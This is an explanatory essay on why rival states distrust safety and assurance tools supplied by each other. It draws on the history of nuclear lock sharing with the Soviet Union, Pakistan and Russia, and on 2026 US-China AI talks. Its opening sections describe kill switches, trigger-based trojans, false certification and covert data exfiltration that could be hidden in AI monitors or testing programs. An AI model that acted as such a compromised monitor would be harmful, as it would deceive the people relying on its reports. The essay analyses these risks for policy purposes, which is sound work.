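# Suspicion of backdoors in safety tools supplied by a rival state

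## What does a state fear when a rival offers it a safety tool?

Rival states can still share an interest in keeping each other's weapons under control, because an accident on one side may kill people on the other. Suppose one military offers another a program for testing autonomous drones. The program runs a drone's control software through thousands of simulated missions and checks whether the drone stayed inside its assigned area, attacked only the kinds of target its orders allowed, and turned back when its operators recalled it. It then reports a pass or a list of failures. The second military has nothing comparable, and its drones would probably be safer with the program, but it may still refuse the offer.

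The supplier is the state that offers a safety tool, and the recipient is the rival that may accept it. A safety tool is any device, software, model or test set meant to keep a weapon under its owner's control or to reduce accidents. The drone-testing program is an assurance tool, a safety tool that tests or monitors a system and reports whether it behaves as required. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone other than the owner read, alter or stop a system.

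Research on cooperation between rivals treats backdoors as one of several dangers. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that a partner could place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure, and they list the exposure of sensitive information as a separate risk. For a recipient, it helps to divide these dangers a little further, by what the tool might do to the recipient.

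### Four different fears

A kill switch is a backdoor that disables a system on command. If the recipient requires each drone to pass the testing program before every flight, the supplier could ground the drones just by making the program withhold the pass. A date hidden in the code or a signal in a software update could trigger this at the start of a war. The fear is much more reasonable for a monitor that is on board the drone and can veto its actions than for a program that runs in a laboratory months before deployment, which cannot stop a drone in flight. Many accounts of Pakistan's dealings with Washington over nuclear locks center on the fear of a kill switch.

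A trojan is a hidden function that makes a system misbehave, or a test report falsely, when a secret trigger appears. An onboard monitor with a trojan could work faultlessly for years and then classify every ship with a certain pattern on its deck as a forbidden target, so that the drone turns away from the supplier's fleet. A trojan in the testing program could do damage without altering the weapon, by passing a drone that should fail. The recipient would then field a certified weapon with a fault that the supplier knows about. False certification is probably the more serious worry with an assurance tool, because a recipient that trusts the tool will tend to stop checking the same things by other means. The supplier has some reason for restraint, because a drone that ignores recall orders endangers everyone. It would be more tempted by faults that would lose the recipient a battle without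 causing an accident, such as a navigation system that fails under one particular kind of jamming.

A state may also fear that the testing program will spy on it. To test a drone, the program has to record how the drone behaves, and that record shows the conditions in which the drone fails. The program could transmit the record when it connects for an update, or hide it in a diagnostic file that the recipient's own engineers send to the supplier when they ask for technical support. The drone's performance wouldn't change, so the recipient might never have a reason to check.

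The remaining fear is that installing the tool may expose secrets even if it contains no backdoor. To fit the tool to its drones, the recipient has to describe their sensors and control interface and write its rules of engagement as test conditions. If the supplier's engineers help with the installation, they learn all of this. A recipient that does the work alone still reveals some information through the questions it asks the supplier. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar problem in tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the tests draw on national security information that could leak to the partner.

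Distinguishing these fears matters because each precaution addresses only some of them. Keeping the program on a computer with no outside connection blocks most routes by which it could send data to the supplier or receive a command to shut down. It does not stop a shutdown triggered by a date already in the code, or a trojan whose trigger arrives with the test data. Reading the source code helps against hidden functions, but it does not protect the secrets that a recipient must reveal to use even a tool that has none. A supplier that publishes its code may therefore be addressing a fear that the recipient does not have.

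### Permissive action links and the supplier's motive

The usual precedent for such an offer comes from nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that interrupts a nuclear weapon's arming sequence until someone enters the right code. A higher command holds the code separately from the crew that handles the weapon, so a thief or mutinous officer who seizes the warhead cannot simply set it off. A supplier might want its rival to have such locks because a warhead fired by a rogue officer may well land on the supplier's territory.

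In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They say this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds a third condition, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts, and argues that the lack of such contact impeded later cooperation with China and Pakistan. A recipient's engineers can read and criticise a basic design and build it with their own parts, so this best-known success carried much less danger of a backdoor than supplying a finished lock would have.

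A good motive for the offer does not remove the suspicion, because a supplier that wants to keep its rival's weapons from going off by accident would also want them to fail in a war. A lock with a hidden second code would serve both interests.

A recipient may also be suspicious because, as American analysts have themselves argued, sharing a good safety tool could strengthen a rival. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may let a driver go faster and take more risks. More controllable AI would probably be put to more military uses, making China a more formidable competitor. The supplier may share the tool anyway because it considers accidents the greater danger, but a recipient that knows the argument can also suspect that the supplier has secretly arranged to offset the advantage it is giving away.

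### Why the recipient cannot be sure

To prove that a tool has no backdoor, a recipient would have to rule out every trigger the supplier might have chosen. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 64 bits, about eight characters of ordinary text, somewhere in the test data. There are 2^64 such strings, or roughly 1.8 × 10^19. A recipient that tried a million every second would need about 585,000 years to try them all, and a single camera image contains far more than 64 bits.

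Engineers can check a tool better by reading its code than by running it. If the program is small and has a complete specification, they can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets it. The proof covers only the code as written, so the software that translates it into machine instructions and the chip that executes them need separate assurance. Reading the code helps little if the tool contains a trained AI model, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which people cannot read as they read source code.

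The supplier's assurance that the tool is clean doesn't give the recipient more reason to believe it either, because an honest supplier and a dishonest one would both say so. An official may even give a false assurance sincerely, if an intelligence service altered the product without telling him.

Strict proof is, however, more than a recipient needs in order to decide. Let B be the value of the tool to the recipient, over and above the best tool it could build for itself. Let L be the loss if the supplier uses a backdoor against it, and p the probability of that happening. Accepting the tool makes sense only if

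B > pL, or equivalently p < B/L.

If the loss of the drone fleet in a war would cost a hundred times what the tool saves in accidents, the recipient should refuse at any probability above 1 per cent. Now suppose that it starts with a suspicion of 20 per cent, and that its inspectors would catch a backdoor, if there were one, with probability d. After an inspection that finds nothing, the suspicion falls to

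p = 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

An inspection that catches half of all backdoors (d = 0.5) leaves p at about 11 per cent, which is still far too high. Getting p below 1 per cent would require catching about 96 per cent of backdoors. These figures are only illustrative, and a recipient with less at stake, or with worse alternatives at home, could accept a much lower detection rate. They suggest why a state might turn down a tool that it believes is probably clean. They also understate the difficulty, because d depends partly on the supplier, who chooses where to hide a backdoor and may know a good deal about how the recipient searches.

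### From nuclear locks to AI

Jason Matheny applied the nuclear precedent to AI policy by calling for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the university profiled him in *CSET's AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. He also served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it on AI and defence. In 2021 the commission recommended that the United States share such techniques with Russia and China.

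Alongside that recommendation, the commission expressed a low opinion of both countries' promises. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it accepted that human judgment must play a part in decisions to take life in armed conflict. It still opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones," as quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

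The two positions are consistent, at least from Washington's point of view. A ban works only if the other side keeps its word, but sharing a sound method of testing weapons helps the United States even if Moscow is hostile, because Russian commanders have their own reasons to avoid accidents. The arrangement is less comfortable for Moscow or Beijing, which would have to trust an American product, while Washington would no longer have to trust their promises.

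There are also technical reasons to doubt the analogy with PALs. A lock does one thing, and the Americans could explain it without explaining the warhead. An assurance tool has to test the weapon's behaviour in detail, and the knowledge inside it may have other uses. RAND gives several examples. A test that measures how well an AI system can help with offensive cyber operations could also be used to train a system to do so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters hold. Research into the inner workings of models, which many pursue for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

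RAND concludes that Washington would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting than sharing technical work. Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical cooperation, but they consider research on verification mechanisms (ways of checking what another party is doing with AI) and on shared protocols most suitable. Neither proposal involves sending a rival a finished program to run on its weapons.

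### Official talks up to November 2026

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, who give this chronology, say cooperation between the governments is much more limited than cooperation between the two countries' researchers or companies.

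The talks took a more regular form in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. According to the two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November. The governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither statement, as quoted there, mentions sharing tools.

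US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer on 10 November. He told an audience in New York that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The quoted remark concerns testing methods, apparently for advanced models in general, and does not mention weapons software. A recipient can study a method and apply it with its own programs, so exchanging practices would raise little fear of a backdoor, though it might still reveal what each side tests for.

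Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), used more general terms, reporting that Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Assurance tools could help check a commitment of this kind, but Bessent announced no means of checking it. Conditions were also unfavourable to a transfer of software. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent defended the American technological lead as the best protection against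 "dangerous" Chinese models.

In press accounts of these meetings up to 21 November 2026, neither government mentions offering the other an assurance tool or asking for one. No military is publicly known to have given AI assurance software to a rival, though a secret transfer is possible and would leave little public trace. The arguments for sharing such software and for suspecting it therefore both rely on analogies, chiefly with nuclear locks.

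## Did Pakistan refuse American nuclear locks because it feared a kill switch?

In the best-known account of the episode, David Sanger and William Broad reported that the Bush administration debated sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan and decided that the law did not allow it. They mentioned the kill switch only afterwards, as an additional difficulty. The New York Times published their article on 18 November 2007, and the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007) reprinted it. Pakistan is still the usual example of a nuclear-armed state that turned down a safety tool because it distrusted the supplier. In that more familiar version, Washington offered PALs after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Pakistan's generals refused because they feared a kill switch.

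### From the 1998 tests to the aid programme

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Lavoy (2007) writes in *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* that Pakistan had until then only vaguely defined who commanded its arsenal. In 1999 it created the Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation that oversees the weapons' development, custody and use. American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan right after the 1998 tests, but the Clinton administration still hoped to make Pakistan give up the weapons.

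The idea of sharing American nuclear safety technology with Pakistan was circulating well before September 2001. In the spring of 1999, an Islamabad newspaper reported that the prime minister held the final authority to launch nuclear weapons. That October, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. A month later, Todd Sechser, a researcher on South Asian nuclear issues, argued in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) that this authority was merely symbolic without coded locks. He urged Washington to consider declassifying early versions of its safety mechanisms for India and Pakistan to use. The next summer, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons and Ballistic Missile Proliferation in India and Pakistan* (2000) listed technological assistance for safer arsenals among four broad approaches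 open to the US government.

The September 11 attacks made the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons urgent, because some officials feared that the Taliban would seek Pakistani warheads once American forces entered Afghanistan. Accounts of whether the two governments discussed the matter in those weeks conflict. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security*, two Pakistani officials told the New York Times that the Americans had raised the security of Pakistan's weapons with them. On 10 October 2001, a US administration official flatly denied any such discussion since the attacks, while a South Asian diplomat said that talks begun after the 1998 nuclear tests had continued. All four spoke anonymously. In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf recalled "immense pressure" from the United States over the arsenal, but he did not say what equipment or technology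 the Americans had offered.

The United States then ran a secret aid programme worth almost $100 million over six years. According to Sanger and Broad, it paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and equipment for tracking material that left secure areas. It also funded training in the United States and a training centre in Pakistan, which was still far from complete in 2007. A week before their report, the Washington Post had reported that the United States had sent intrusion detectors and identification systems, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security*. The programme made up slightly less than 1 per cent of known American aid to Pakistan in those years and did not include PALs.

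### Who says that Pakistan feared a kill switch?

In *No PALs For Paks* (2007), Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, took the Times report as definitive evidence that the United States had not shared PAL technology with Pakistan. The report also counts against the story that Pakistan refused the locks, since Washington had decided not to offer them.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the aid as including technical measures to prevent unauthorised or accidental use of nuclear weapons, which is the purpose of a PAL, but the phrase could cover advice about how such locks work. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about its safeguards, but not the technologies themselves. Neither statement shows that anyone offered Pakistan a finished device.

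The evidence that Pakistan feared a kill switch is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Sanger and Broad wrote that the Pakistanis suspected a secret "kill switch" in any American-made technology placed in their warheads, but they named no source for this and quoted no Pakistani saying it. They had interviewed American officials and nuclear experts over several years, so they may have been reporting what Americans believed Pakistan thought. Even if that belief was mistaken, it could have mattered, because American officials who expected Pakistan to refuse would have had less reason to fight their own lawyers.

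For *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked several people with knowledge of the episode why the transfer never happened. Neil Joeck, who worked on South Asia for the US government, told him that Pakistan would never have trusted such help. Joeck is a named official, so his judgment is a better source than an unattributed sentence, but it concerns what Pakistan would have done with an offer and doesn't record a refusal.

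Such a fear would have been reasonable. According to Sanger and Broad, most PALs disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong entries, and some set off a small explosion that makes the warhead useless. An American lock could therefore contain, as a known feature, a mechanism for destroying the weapon it protects. The Pakistanis would have had to satisfy themselves that only wrong entries could trigger it. If they were mistaken, they could have lost the weapons they rely on to offset India's larger conventional forces.

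### Did the law forbid it?

The legal explanation comes from the same newspaper report, but it has better support elsewhere. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it tested too late to qualify as a nuclear power. The treaty bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping such a state acquire nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons". The US Atomic Energy Act separately restricts nuclear cooperation with other countries. In October 2001, a Bush administration official told the Arms Control Association that the administration was mindful of its obligations under both. The official was anonymous, but he spoke at the time of the decision, and both texts are public.

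How much they forbid is less clear. Sechser cited legal scholars who held that the NPT prohibits help with producing weapons but does not expressly forbid help with safeguarding existing ones. The dispute is largely about the word "control". A coded lock strengthens a government's control over its own crews, so a cautious lawyer could call it forbidden assistance. On the other reading, Pakistan had already acquired its weapons and control over them, and a lock would only make theft or mutiny less dangerous. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called the objection that the technology was classified "nonsense" and wanted to help any country that got the bomb, including Iran, to prevent unauthorised use.

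American practice suggests that the government could get round legal obstacles when it wanted to. From the early 1970s, the United States helped France improve its warheads through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their approach and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. After the Cold War, Washington and Moscow declassified warhead information so that they could exchange safety techniques. These precedents do not settle the Pakistani case, because France and Russia qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and Pakistan does not. But in both cases officials looked for a way round a restriction, which the State Department apparently did not want to do for Pakistan.

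The aid programme makes the legal explanation harder to accept in full. According to Sanger and Broad, the legal analysis after the attacks found that helping Pakistan's weapons programme would break American and international law, even if the help consisted only of protective gear. Washington then sent protective gear, some of it meant for securing warheads. Its lawyers may have distinguished equipment for guarding a site from equipment that becomes part of a weapon. In 2005, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* made a similar distinction, judging that aid for securing nuclear material would be more feasible under existing law than aid for securing weapons.

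Congress had meanwhile asked for more than physical barriers. A 2002 law made it American policy to work with both countries, where appropriate and consistently with the NPT, to establish "modern, effective" systems against unauthorised use, accidental use and theft by 30 September 2003. The law added that such dialogue would not imply recognition of either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Politicians in Washington therefore supported making the arsenals safer but were reluctant to appear to approve of them.

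Officials also had non-legal reasons not to share PALs. Some feared that doing so would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, the same worry that had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China in the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service inferred that measures against unauthorised use might make weapons easier to deploy and so increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Given these objections, a restrictive reading of the treaty would have suited many in the administration.

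### The request for weapon designs

Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked on arms control in the Strategic Plans Division, remembers a more practical obstacle. He told Ding that American officials asked for the broader designs of Pakistan's weapons, whereas Pakistan wanted only the general concept of the locks. Khan is the most valuable witness on this point because he comes from the recipient's side and describes a specific disagreement. But he was speaking many years later, and the Americans involved may have understood the exchange differently. His account is also hard to reconcile with the legal explanation. If sharing the technology was illegal, it is unclear why American officials needed the designs, unless technical staff were exploring what might be possible before the lawyers ruled.

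The request may have been honest. A PAL is hard to make largely because it must be buried so deep inside the weapon that a thief cannot bypass it, and an adviser who does not know the weapon's layout cannot say where the lock should go. But drawings that show the layout would also help an adversary disable the warhead. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, told Ding that the Pakistanis feared a "fishing expedition". Krepon was a well-connected outsider, so his report is second-hand, but it agrees with Khan's. Both describe a fear of what Pakistan would have to reveal to get help, and that fear would have remained even if every American lock had been free of backdoors. The French procedure would not have removed that fear either, because it began with the recipient describing its own warheads.

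Ding's own explanation is that complex safety technology depends on know-how that engineers pass on in person, and that they can do this without giving away secrets only if they have built trust by working together. American and Pakistani weapons laboratories had no such relationship. Ding inferred this explanation later by comparing several cases, and it accounts well for the quarrel over designs. But it is hard to separate from the other explanations, since the laboratories lacked ties partly because American law discouraged them and partly because Pakistan did not want foreigners in its facilities. According to Sanger and Broad, the American scientists generally favoured sharing, and the opposition came from officials at agencies such as the State Department.

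Politics inside Pakistan would also have made an American lock hard to accept. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment told a Senate committee that no amount of aid would change the course of the nuclear programme, because no Pakistani leader could appear to be selling out the weapons to the Americans (Dalton 2016, *Pakistan*). He was discussing limits on the arsenal, fifteen years after the debate over PALs, but his argument applies at least as strongly to a foreign device inside the warheads. Musharraf would have been especially vulnerable to that charge in late 2001, when his support for the American campaign in Afghanistan was already causing unrest at home.

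### Pakistan's own codes

Pakistan may have built the locks itself. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, a paper on the country's command system, Khan (2019) writes that Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes built into them at assembly. He says the National Command Authority, the country's highest nuclear decision-making body, must authorise the use of a weapon. The Strategic Plans Division then releases the codes, and someone must enter them before the weapon will work. Khan thinks these controls are unlikely to match the technology that the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War.

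It is odd for a former insider to write "likely" about such a basic fact. He may be guarding a secret, or he may have left before the engineers finished the work. Officials still in office have usually been less specific. In September 2001, before any American equipment is known to have arrived, Musharraf told CNN that the command and control arrangements were "very, very secure". Khalid Kidwai, who had left the Strategic Plans Division after directing it for many years, said in a 2015 speech at Stanford that its procedures kept every weapon under central control in peace, crisis and war. His claim is about results and could be true without any particular kind of lock.

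Outsiders can check very little of this. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that Pakistan does not regularly publish official documents on its nuclear posture, and that the details that emerge usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves. Dalton told the senators that most public knowledge of the programme is what Pakistan wants India and the world to know. Pakistan has good reason to claim secure locks whether or not it has them, because the claim reassures Washington and has no downside. Khan's word makes it plausible that some code system exists, but its quality is unknown.

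A home-built system would fit what Khan told Ding about wanting only the concept. He writes that the Strategic Plans Division studied the command systems of all the major powers before building its own, so it could have borrowed the idea of a coded lock without accepting anyone's hardware. Pakistan also had less need of an American lock in peacetime, when by most accounts it keeps warheads separate from missiles. A lock is most useful in a crisis, when the army may disperse assembled weapons to the field, but that is also when Pakistan would most fear that a foreign part might stop them from working.

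### Inside the warhead and outside it

Pakistan's response to the 2007 report distinguished between help it would accept and help it would not. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Foreign Office called the story distorted but confirmed the cooperation, which it described as rudimentary training, ideas for better surveillance and basic equipment for detecting smuggled nuclear material. It also said that Pakistan's "red lines" had always protected its own control and safety procedures. The statement was made partly to calm opinion at home and probably understates the scale of the programme, but its account of the limits matches American accounts of being kept at a distance.

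The fences and sensors also drew suspicion. Sanger and Broad report that many in Pakistan's military believed the programme secretly aimed to learn how to find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it. The Pakistanis often would not show American officials where or how they used the equipment, because that would have revealed where the weapons were. They had other countries to consider too. The Congressional Research Service noted that rumours of an Indian or even Israeli strike on the arsenal spread in Pakistan whenever there was a crisis.

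Pakistan could accept equipment of this kind and still take precautions against the supplier. A fence protects a bunker even if the supplier never learns which bunker it surrounds. Guards can take a camera apart or disconnect it from any outside network, and if a motion sensor fails, the warhead behind it still works. A PAL, however, has to sit in the firing circuit, where a fault or a hidden command could disable the weapon. The fear of a kill switch therefore applied to devices inside the warhead, while the equipment outside raised a fear of spying, which Pakistan could manage by keeping the Americans away. Russia had accepted similar external equipment in the 1990s.

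On this evidence, suspicion was one of several causes, and perhaps not the decisive one. If Joeck is right, Pakistan would probably have declined a finished American lock even if the lawyers had approved the transfer. But even with complete trust in the Americans, Pakistan would have needed a supplier willing to share, and the officials who opposed sharing prevailed in both 1998 and 2001. The two governments did reach an arrangement, but Pakistan hid so much of what it did with the equipment that a former official who had worked on the programme said "you are never sure what you really accomplished."

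## Why did Moscow accept some American nuclear security help and not other kinds?

Moscow took American help in three periods between the early 1960s and the mid-2000s, and some of it concerned equipment closer to the warhead than anything Pakistan is known to have accepted. The help began in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks known as permissive action links in a public speech. Americans also discussed the locks with Soviet counterparts at a meeting in Chicago and at the 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs talked about disarmament. They explained the locks' purpose and basic principle but handed over no device.

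The strategist Thomas Schelling later remarked that a 12-year-old who had the concept of these early locks could understand the mechanics within minutes. Soviet engineers would have to build any lock themselves, so the worst the Americans could have done was recommend something harmful. A coded lock does have a drawback, because crews who survive a surprise attack cannot retaliate if the attack has killed everyone who holds the codes, but Soviet planners could judge that themselves.

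Moscow also had its own reason to listen, because the Soviet leadership was anxious about West German soldiers getting control of American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. President Kennedy had ordered PALs for those weapons in June 1962, so news of the locks was partly reassurance about American forces.

Much less is known about what the Soviet Union did with the idea. In the early 1960s it relied heavily on storing warheads apart from their missiles, under separate guard. It eventually put coded locks on its weapons, but it might have developed them without American prompting. The familiar accounts of the disclosure come from Americans, and no known Soviet document shows whether officials in Moscow suspected a trick. The episode shows that a rival can share a simple idea without a quarrel over backdoors, but it is weak evidence that Moscow would have refused a finished lock,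 because nobody is known to have offered one.

### Blankets, railcars and containers

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to help Moscow transport, store and dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons. The programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, later became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. Much of what is known about the two sides' dealings comes from *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), in which American and Russian specialists recall their work together. Viktor Mikhailov, who would soon become Russia's minister of atomic energy, led a Soviet delegation to Washington in November 1991. According to David Nokes of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, Mikhailov was most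 interested in emergency response equipment and containers for plutonium.

Sandia supplied armoured blankets to protect weapons in transit and helped make Russian railcars more secure. The largest delivery was about 28,000 containers for plutonium from dismantled warheads, which Russia received for a new storage facility. As with the fences and sensors in Pakistan, the realistic danger was spying, in this case through a hidden tracking device. Russian technicians could look for one by taking a sample blanket or container apart.

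Even a container required some disclosure. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project at Sandia, recalled "delicate issues" over the size of the plutonium cores and the heat they gave off, because an engineer has to know both to design a safe container. The two sides resolved this by involving Russian designers from the start. Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at VNIIEF, the weapons institute in Sarov, reviewed the specifications and the first impact and fire tests with the Americans in December 1992. VNIIEF developed its own container to international standards in 1994, and the model made for the storage facility followed a VNIIEF design. Russia therefore received American-made containers that its own weapons designers understood.

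Russian specialists also controlled much of the later security work. *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a Stanley Foundation brief on an October 2014 conference, reports that the United States mostly paid for and inspected improvements that Russians had designed and installed. In 1992 the atomic energy ministry chose VNIIA, the Moscow institute that most resembles Sandia, as its lead supplier of equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Yuri Barmakov, then VNIIA's director, said this brought his institute into all dealings with American and European specialists on the subject. Anyone trying to install a tampered sensor at a Russian storage site would therefore have had to get it past weapons engineers.

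Certification gave Russian officials another chance to examine foreign equipment. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets required a certificate for products used to protect secret information, and several security agencies shared responsibility for issuing them. Little is known about how thoroughly they examined American equipment. For the storage facility, VNIIEF developed a system for detecting foreign objects inside the containers. It would presumably have detected a large enough planted transmitter, but it may have had a more ordinary purpose, such as checking that nobody had swapped the contents.

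The Russians were stricter about visitors than about equipment. American officials often insisted on seeing the sites to confirm that contractors had done the work Washington was paying for. Participants in the Stanley Foundation conference generally agreed that Russian officials had never liked these visits. Some suggested giving Russians similar access to American sites, and others thought Washington could confirm an installation without sending anyone. Sandia and VNIIEF had already worked on a partial substitute. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* describes systems that would report continuously on stored nuclear material, reducing the need for intrusive visits. Such a system replaces a visitor with a permanent sensor, which is better for the host only if it can be sure that the sensor reports nothing beyond what the two sides have agreed to share.

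Over two decades Russia also became less dependent on foreign suppliers. One participant at the 2014 conference recalled that Russia had a single, state-sponsored company for physical protection when the work began, and said that dozens of small companies had since begun competing for the business. American money had helped create a domestic industry that could replace American equipment.

### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

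The two governments' cooperation moved closer to the warhead itself in December 1994, when they signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. By then their weapons scientists had been working together for several years. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other bring instruments to one of its underground nuclear tests. One way to measure the power of such an explosion is to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens it.

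The Soviet side worried that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals containing secrets about the bomb. According to Evgeny Avrorin, scientific leader of the weapons institute VNIITF, his colleagues at first struggled to explain this worry without giving away the secret. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. The worry was that a cable working as intended would record too much, and the filter prevented this without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions.

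In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to talk privately about taking warheads apart. Ilkaev listed some subjects the Americans might help with and warned that both sides would have to manage such work carefully. While Washington considered its answer, Sandia's vice president Roger Hagengruber set aside $1 million from the weapons budget for contacts with the Russian laboratories. By the end of September 1993 the American laboratories had 40 joint projects under way, worth only $500,000 in total. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF said the meetings showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Vladimir Rogachev of VNIIEF said some Russian agencies still resisted the agreement.

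Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF told the roundtable that the participants divided information into three classes: information that could never be exchanged, information that only American and Russian specialists could share with each other, and information open to anyone. One of three working groups dealt with protecting warheads from the outside, during storage and transport. Its Russian co-chairman, German Smirnov, said this was the least sensitive subject, so the group could move faster and deliver a good deal of equipment.

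Moscow could accept know-how more easily than hardware, even on very sensitive subjects. At a dismantlement workshop in Sarov in June 2000, scientists from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory explained how they used a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other warhead components. The Russians were delighted and said that the United States had given them "a gift". The technique carried little risk of sabotage because a Russian chemist could buy the solvent anywhere and test it on a sample.

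In at least one case Moscow wanted American hardware and Washington refused to supply it. After a meeting between Mikhailov and the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the Russians believed they would receive modern high-speed computers to help maintain their warheads without nuclear tests. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and Freedman said the matter remained a sore point for years. American computers in a Russian weapons laboratory would have been an obvious place for spying software. The Russians may have planned to keep them disconnected and inspect them closely, but their interest suggests that fear of backdoors did not always outweigh the value of the equipment, especially when Russia could not easily make it.

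### TOBOS

The exchange's most ambitious hardware project, TOBOS, was a set of systems for monitoring warheads in their containers. The name is short for a Russian phrase meaning roughly "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems". Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA gave the roundtable the fullest account of it.

At first, the two countries worked on separate systems. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed AMIS, which monitored the condition of a warhead inside its container, while Sandia was developing its own system, the T-1. Greg Mann of Sandia remembers AMIS as a joint project of the two laboratories, whereas Sviridov calls it a Russian system. They may be describing different parts of the work, since the Americans contributed to the project but Russians designed the equipment. The title of a 2005 VNIIA conference paper, *Russian technologies to provide security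 and monitoring of NW containers during transportation*, supports Sviridov's view that the technology was Russian.

Sandia and VNIIA then exchanged systems for testing: VNIIA examined a T-1 from Sandia, and Sandia examined an AMIS from VNIIA. Both systems worked and did much the same job. Russian engineers could study the American equipment in a laboratory, compare results and copy good ideas without relying on the T-1 to guard real weapons, so a backdoor in it would have gained the United States very little.

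Sandia and VNIIA did their storage work in a refurbished building in southern Moscow, which opened as a test site in December 1999. VNIIA proposed setting it up as an unclassified imitation of a military warhead store. Engineers could try out alarms, access controls and inventory systems there without any American seeing a real storage site.

The next step needed the consent of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian Defence Ministry that looks after nuclear weapons. Its officers saw the test results and agreed to let their own institutes test the technique. After long discussions, they offered sites at a Defence Ministry research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg, where specialists tested versions of AMIS for storage, road vehicles and trains. When the project ended, work continued on installing some of the technologies at Defence Ministry facilities.

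Ding's study of these exchanges, which also supplied much of the evidence on Pakistan, describes an American role limited mainly to helping with test sites and troubleshooting. The two sides did not share access codes or data on how well the equipment performed, which protected Russia after the Americans left. Without the codes, an engineer who knew the general design still could not log in to the system or forge a valid message. Without the performance data, he would not know which kinds of tampering the equipment tended to miss.

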